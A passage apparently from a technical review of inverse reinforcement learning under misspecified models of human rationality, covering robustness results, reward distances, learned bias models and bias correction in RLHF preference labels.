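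| Observer's model | Right best policies for | Right ranking of policies for |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only rational people who use every equally good action | Nobody, except with one state and two actions |
| Boltzmann rationality | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy people with any noise level |

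The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of modeling mistakes. With the person who slips 10 percent of the time regardless of the stakes, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will misjudge how much the person's rewards differ but will still identify the best action. The observer can also identify it under many other kinds of noise, but not when a bias makes the wrong action the most common one, as with the short-sighted driver who always overtakes.

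These criteria treat a slightly wrong ranking the same as a completely reversed one. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate replace them with a measure of how wrong the reward is. Let f be the observer's behavior model and g the person's true one. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. R₂ is the true reward function and R₁ is one the observer could infer from the behavior.
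- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the observer would also do well if the model were correct.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g are not identical.

These conditions apply to every reward function under consideration, so a single bad pair is enough to violate them.

### How far apart two rewards are

The definition needs a way to measure the distance between reward functions. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between parameters, which Skalse and Abate consider misleading. Suppose three actions have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by 100 gives rewards that are far from the originals by that measure but lead to the same decisions. Rewards of 0.003, 0.001 and 0 are very close to −0.003, −0.001 and 0, but they rank the actions in the opposite order.

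Skalse and Abate instead use a STARC ("standardized reward comparison") distance. They first replace each reward function with the smallest function that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. They then scale both results to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them.

With a single state, the first step subtracts the average. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, and after scaling they are 0.77, −0.15 and −0.62. If the middle reward were 2, the scaled rewards would be 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77. The STARC distance between these two reward functions is 0.19, on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much a machine could lose by following one reward function when the other is true, as a share of the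 difference in reward between the best and worst policies.

Skalse and Abate use this measure to describe exactly which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates. It tolerates a mistake only if the person acts just as the model predicts for some other reward function within ε of the true one. The person's departures from the model therefore have to look like the pursuit of a slightly different goal.

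Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, a small difference in behavior does not guarantee a small difference in reward. In the two-action choice with β = 1, someone with θ = 0.01 takes the first action 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with θ = −0.01 takes it 49.75 percent of the time. These rewards are as far apart as possible on the STARC measure, though their squared difference is only 0.0004. An observer who confuses them will choose the wrong action but lose only 0.01 in reward.

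Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer synthesis that this argument relies on people who are almost indifferent, which may be unlikely. Requiring reward functions to have a certain overall size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behavior, with only a tiny part that does.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

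The result about discounting doesn't rely on indifference. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for every behavior model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three in the table, provided the person's actions affect what happens next. The observer is left with no useful guarantee, because a reward function that values everything equally is exactly 0.5 from any reward function that doesn't. By choosing it, the observer could guarantee an error of no more than 0.5 without watching the person.

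Suppose a person can go from A to C directly, for a reward of 1, or through B, for no reward. The person's discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98. At 0.98, a penalty of 980 for entering B and a reward of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel out, as in any potential shaping, so the observer might infer a reward function that includes both. At 0.99, the reward for leaving B is worth 990, so the inferred function overvalues the route through B by 10. A machine that uses this function with the correct discount factor would take the person through B.

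A smaller mistake can do the same damage if the invented amounts are larger. If the discount factor is off by only 0.0001, the charge and the payment need to be about a hundred times as large.

An error in the transition probabilities can do similar harm through redistribution. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with dry or icy ground, whose edges wrap around. On dry ground, each move goes where the person intends. On ice, it goes straight or to either neighboring diagonal, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one person gets 1 for any move toward the right, including diagonal ones. Another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, and the signs are reversed for moves to the left. On ice, trying to go right gives both people an average of 1, so they behave identically. On dry ground, the first would want to go right and the second left. An observer who mistakes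 the ice for dry ground will draw the same conclusion about both people and be wrong about at least one of them.

The example uses a large mistake about the ground, but the theorem covers any mistake, however small. As with discounting, a smaller mistake requires larger invented rewards.

### Which result describes practice

Besides the distance measure, Skalse and Abate criticize two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. This is false for most real problems, because potential shaping alone produces infinitely many others that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate issue, but the example with A, B and C suggests that it isn't. The small error in the discount factor did harm there only because the observer could choose among many equally good fits.

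The other assumption is strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate call "rather opaque" and largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues do explain the idea behind it and give a counterexample. The small errors in their experiments support it only indirectly. They warn that an observer who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could infer a very bad reward without knowing it.

The example with A, B and C also shows how the two theories are consistent. The invented charge and payment distort the reward by the size of the payment times the error in the discount factor, here 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the observer knows that no single reward is larger than 10, the distortion can't exceed 0.1, which is too small to outweigh the reward of 1 for going directly. Hong and colleagues' bound for discounting contains the same two factors, R_max and the error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate's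 theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, so even a very small error can cause a large distortion if the reward is large enough.

Skalse and Abate recognize that restricting the rewards can change their results. For instance, if the observer knows that the person gets a reward for only one transition, the theorem about discounting no longer applies. They also describe a less strict version of their test. Suppose the true reward function has a 95 percent probability of belonging to a set of plausible ones, and the observer always chooses from that set when a reward function in it can explain the behavior. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. Simple reward functions might form such a set, though nobody has shown that human wants fall within it.

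Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for an observer who estimates a few weights on well-chosen features and uses them in the same environment. It agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that modeling the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked well. The worst case matters more when the reward function has many free parameters, like the 360 million in the one for Google Maps routes, or when a machine will use the reward under different conditions. It also matters more when a rare failure would do serious harm, even if the average error is small.

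More data won't correct a wrong model of behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioral misspecification, where the person doesn't act as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the observer's estimation method can't represent the right answer. A more flexible method can reduce statistical misspecification, but with behavioral misspecification the observer may converge on a single, well-defined reward function that isn't the person's.

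### Methods that allow for mistakes

Some recent methods have guarantees for a restricted kind of mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that in every environment the observer might use, a person acts just as the model predicts for a reward close to the true one. This resembles the condition that Skalse and Abate derived for the Boltzmann model. A person who acts more randomly or less randomly than the observer thinks satisfies the assumption, because a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. The person's shortfall then grows with the square of the mismatch, and the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does.

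*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner who can't see the whole state and tracks the hidden part with a slightly wrong model of the dynamics. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the learner fits a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so reducing that error by a factor of 100 reduces the bias by a factor of 10. Hong and colleagues' bound has the same form, since it limits the squared error by the divergence.

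Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, implements their worst-case rule, which picks the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. The algorithm can combine imperfect demonstrations with comparisons between trajectories or policies.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and passes balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The observer wants to know how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons fit a range of reward functions, which put the figure anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward function that fit the data could be off by as much as 1.64.

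The warning is more useful than the estimate here. Because the range includes negative values, the observer can't yet tell which policy Alice prefers.

This approach also needs a limit on the size of rewards, and Rob-ReL keeps them between 0 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show in their work on reward centroids that without such a limit, in some problems every available policy looks infinitely bad under some reward function that fits the data, so the observer can't use the worst case to choose between policies. Even with a limit, understating a demonstrator's shortfall can exclude the true reward, as with the two doctors, and the reported maximum error may then be too small.

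## Learning the bias from data

The guarantees for small modeling mistakes help only an observer whose model of behavior is already nearly right. Chan and colleagues gave the observer an exact model in the simulations where irrationality helped most. An observer of real people must obtain a model, and the obvious source is the behavior itself.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone is not enough to infer what a person wants. Someone who walks to a café every morning may like the café and plan well, hate it and plan so badly that they always get the opposite of what they want, or want nothing at all and walk there regardless. If the behavior model is free to vary, any reward function can fit any behavior. Watching the person in more places doesn't help, because each of these explanations can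 be extended to cover whatever they do next.

The last two explanations seem contrived, so it is tempting to rule them out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the behavior model and the reward function. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of these complete explanations:

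- The person wants nothing and follows this policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs in the true explanation also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the three above. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

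People nonetheless judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An observer also needs such assumptions, or information from outside the behavior.

### Practice tasks with known rewards

Suppose a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late. If we know that the student wanted to meet the deadline, we can infer from the delay how the student misjudges time and correct for that in the next task. An observer could use tasks like this, where the goal is known, to fit a single number, like the β fitted to each type of feedback in the colored grids, or to learn an entire behavior model.

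Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the entire model. They represented it with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated substitution that solves the Bellman equation. Their first algorithm uses 7,000 policies with known rewards to train the network to turn each reward function into the matching policy. It then freezes the network and, for each of 1,000 policies with unknown rewards, adjusts a guess at the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did.

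The second algorithm has no known rewards and instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses the trained network to infer rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. Both algorithms also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different habits for different tasks.

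The tests used grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated demonstrators were of six types, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The overconfident type overestimates the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident type underestimates it. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine would collect by planning with the inferred reward function. The first four columns of scores use the same type of network, and the last replaces it with an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behavior.

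| Demonstrator | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Learned, known rewards | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
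| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Boltzmann, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

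On average, the two learning algorithms beat the Boltzmann default by about 10 and 7 points. Much of this gain comes from the default's assumption that demonstrators are noisy, rather than from learning their biases. The default does badly with every noiseless demonstrator, including the optimal one. With the six noisy demonstrators, where its assumption holds, the algorithm without known rewards averages only one point more than the default (85.8 against 84.8). Known rewards help more, but mainly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters.

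The network itself also loses a lot of accuracy. When the demonstrator is optimal and the observer correctly assumes so, the exact planner scores 98.1 and the network only 87.3. That loss of about 11 points is larger than either algorithm's average gain over the Boltzmann default. For all six noiseless demonstrators, the exact planner scores higher when it ignores the bias than the networks do when they learn it. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring the bias does so little harm here partly because a biased demonstrator who still ends up on the best square shows the observer where it is, and a machine needs little other information to do well.

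The impossibility result matters in practice. Without the near-optimal start, the algorithm adjusted the network and the rewards together from scratch, and the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum on average. Yet this version was better at predicting the demonstrators' moves on new grids. It predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 percent with the near-optimal start.

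With known rewards, the observer in the table recovers more from the noisy naive demonstrator (98.5) than from the optimal one (86.9), which resembles the advantage that Chan and colleagues found. But the exact planner recovers 98.1 from the optimal demonstrator, so that demonstrator's behavior contained the information and the network failed to extract it.

### Going straight from behavior to reward

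If the learned planner is the weak point, the observer can try to infer rewards without one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also starts from behavior with known rewards, but trains a network to map behavior to reward without representing how the person plans. The network condenses a few recordings of behavior into a list of numbers that describes the task, then uses that list to predict the reward in any given state.

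Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction converges to the average of the reward functions that could have produced the behavior, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose some behavior is equally likely to mean that A is worth 10 and B nothing, or that A is worth nothing and B is worth 6. The network predicts 5 for A and 3 for B, so a machine that follows these predictions picks A. Nobody with the same evidence could choose better on average, because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. But the behavior is still ambiguous, and half the time A will be worth nothing.

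On the grids from Shah and colleagues' study, a version of this method scored near the maximum for every type of demonstrator, and it matched or beat the earlier algorithm with known rewards in all twelve cases. This confirms that the biases in that test obscured very little about the reward. The earlier algorithms lost accuracy because of how they searched for it.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using scripted demonstrations that were often poor. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only reached toward the goal, as if pointing at it. On a scale where 0 means no progress toward the goal and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

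The method worked much better with systematic errors than with random ones. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of the goal is useless to copy, but each goal produces a different movement, so the network can learn to reverse the error. The imaginary person whose actions encode the reward is informative for the same reason.

The main drawback is the amount of training data needed. In the robot tests, the network usually learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. With only 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 on a simple reaching task and from 0.78 to 0.02 on the pick-and-carry task. The inferred reward could also be badly wrong in states that the labels didn't cover, and a robot trained on it sometimes exploited those errors.

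The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way when the network is trained and when it is used. An experimenter can create known rewards by paying people for points in a game, but people may plan differently for points than for things they care about. If so, a network trained on the game would infer the wrong rewards in other settings.

### Estimating a bias when the reward is known

Known rewards can also help an observer estimate one specific bias, which requires much less data. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. At the start of a trip, the driver in their model chooses a set of objects C to notice, then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. If the driver has a bias about ice, the probability of choosing C is proportional to

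exp( V(C) − |C| + λ n(C) )

Here V(C) is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, |C| is the number of objects noticed, which stands for mental effort, and n(C) is how many of them are ice patches. The bias λ is negative for a driver who tends to overlook ice. In one example with two ice patches, a driver with λ = −10 drives over the first but avoids the second, while a driver with λ = −100 drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

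Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips per driver. The estimates were good for ice and cones but much worse for parked cars. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so nearly every driver notices parked cars whatever their bias. An observer can learn a bias, like a reward, only where it changes behavior.

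A second test also used simulated drivers, this time 215 of them in ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads. The cars around them followed routes that people had driven. The observer recovered three attention biases from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work the harder problem of learning the reward and the bias together.

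They also tested what happens when an observer explains inattention as a preference. They took 100 trips by a driver who tends to overlook ice and fitted a model of a driver who notices everything but may enjoy driving on ice. They fitted the bonuses for ice, the amount of noise and the discount factor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The fitted driver crossed only the first, behaved much more noisily, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

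Banerjee and colleagues present this as a case that no sensible reward function explains, but they tried only a few additions to the true reward. A flexible enough reward function would match how often the driver takes each action in each place. Rawat and Rust point out that under the maximum-entropy model, using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as the reward always fits perfectly. But this reward function only restates the behavior, much like the explanation in which a person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, so a machine that followed it would also drive over the ice.

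### Separating wants from beliefs

Economists who study sequential choices have faced the same problem for decades. They want to recover a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten states and two actions, the policy consists of only ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The rewards alone are 20 numbers, and the beliefs are another 180.

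Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions that close this gap. One is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The economist can then estimate the beliefs from what happens after each action. If the discount factor and the reward of one anchor action in each state are also known, ten unknown rewards remain, and the ten probabilities determine them.

Rational expectations assumes that people's beliefs are unbiased. Suppose someone values a prize at 4 and has a 25 percent chance of winning it in a gamble, but optimistically believes the chance is 50 percent. They value the gamble at 2. An observer who assumes rational expectations concludes that they value the prize at 8, since a quarter of 8 is 2. The observer's model fits the person's choices perfectly but overestimates how much they value the prize, because it leaves out their optimism. Rawat and Rust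 warn that a wrong assumption about the anchor action causes a similar problem, in which the estimated rewards fit the behavior but may give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

Researchers can also assume they know the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players choose to serve. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, this let them estimate how the players thought each serve would affect their chances of winning. In the experiments with drivers behind an erratic leader, researchers used a related method, inferring the reward from moments when nothing was uncertain.

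Differences between people can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues, who show that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factors by watching experts with different planning horizons. This comes closer than the other methods to learning a bias from behavior, but the observer still has to assume that the experts share a reward function and differ in how far ahead they look.

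### Suspect labels in language-model training

People who give feedback for training language models usually compare answers instead of demonstrating a task, and engineers typically fit a reward model to these comparisons by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the answers, so the strength of each preference has to be inferred from inconsistency. With β = 1, the fitted reward gap between two answers is 2.2 if 90 percent of comparisons favor the same answer and 0.4 if 60 percent do, even if the agreement comes from a shared bias.

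The most direct attempt to correct for this is the approach in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which lowers β for labels that a second language model suspects of bias. If this judge puts the probability of bias in the chosen answer at D, the label's β is

β = 1 / (1 + exp( k (D − τ) ))

where τ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and τ was 0.4. A label with D = 0.2 then has β = 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has β = 0.002. With so steep a curve, the formula works almost like a switch.

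The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. Both sets had artificial labels, usually three biased ones for each correct one.

Separate values of β, which had raised accuracy to 67.6 percent on the larger set, also helped there at other ratios of biased to correct labels. With equal numbers of each, the trained model answered 82.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 47.9 percent when β was fixed at 1. With five biased labels for each correct one, it answered 53.5 percent correctly, compared with 1.8 percent for the fixed β. On the smaller set, the method reached 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for a fixed β. It also scored 8 points higher than the same language model before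 training, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only 21 test questions.

The judge's assessment of the chosen answer matters because people can still answer a tricky question well. When the researchers scored only how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller set dropped to 9.4 percent, no better than with a fixed β. That version gives people who avoided the bias as little weight as those who showed it.

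The judge determines which preferences count as mistakes, so it supplies the outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. For the larger set, the researchers corrected the judge with 20 labeled examples of each bias, and they chose k and τ using questions whose correct answers they knew. They acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but argue that they do so only where psychologists have long documented poor choices.

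This method protects the reward model from biased judgments without learning anything from them. A label with β = 0.002 has about 400 times less influence on early training than one with β = 0.998. An observer who knew how the bias worked could learn from the biased judgments too. Suppose a tempting answer attracts people as if it were worth 2 more than it is, and β = 1. If the correct answer is really better by 1, 73 percent of people choose the tempting one. If it is better by 3, only 27 percent do. The observer could therefore work out the true gap from the percentage, even when most people choose the wrong answer.

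The artificial labels could not have tested this, because the ratio of biased to correct labels did not depend on how much better the correct answer was. Real people may well give in to a bias more often when the two answers are close in quality. If so, discarding their biased judgments also removes information about how close the answers are.

### Changing people to fit the model

An observer can also try to get people to behave as its model assumes, instead of fitting the model to their behavior. Chan and colleagues think it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally, so they find it encouraging that irrational behavior can reveal more about rewards than rational behavior. They suggest training demonstrators to act myopically, which would take direct advantage of this.

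The closest experiments with real people concern comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people watch pairs of short clips from a delivery game and say which they preferred. In this game, each move costs 1 point, a coin gives 1, and reaching the goal gives 50. The researchers tried to steer people toward one of three ways of judging a clip:

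- Partial return adds up the points collected during the clip.
- Regret measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones.
- Change in expected return counts the points collected during the clip plus how much better or worse the vehicle's prospects have become.

Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins does well by partial return but badly by regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. The last two measures differ only when the game involves chance.

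The table compares each group with a control group that the researchers didn't try to influence. The last column shows whether the target model learned a better reward function from the influenced group's answers than from the control group's.

| What the researchers did | Target | People, influenced and control | Answers closer to target? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Better |
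| Showed each clip's score | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Trained people in the same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Better |
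| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people the scores is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward function. Training and rewording don't have this problem. Rewording could be as simple as replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In the game with chance, though, a question meant to steer people toward change in expected return moved them significantly closer to regret instead.

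Training people to use partial return in the same game made their answers fit the model much better, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a problem identifying rewards under partial return. Removing misspecification is therefore not sufficient, because people can follow the observer's model closely and still leave the reward undetermined. Most of the groups were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a formal test.

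Partial return ignores everything that happens after the clip ends, so steering people toward it resembles asking them to be short-sighted. This makes the study the closest thing to a test of the proposal to train myopic demonstrators. But the study used the same target model to interpret the influenced and uninfluenced answers. To show that short-sighted judgments are more informative, the researchers would have had to compare them with far-sighted judgments interpreted using a model that fits far-sighted judgments. People in the control groups already judged by regret more than by partial return.

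None of these studies shows that real people with a known bias reveal more about their reward function than people who demonstrate a task rationally. To test this directly, an experimenter could give participants a reward function in points and hide it from the observer. Some participants would see only the next few steps of a route, which would fix their planning horizon, while others would get help finding the best route. The observer would then infer the reward function using the correct model of how each group plans, and the experimenter would compare the observer's log loss between the two groups.
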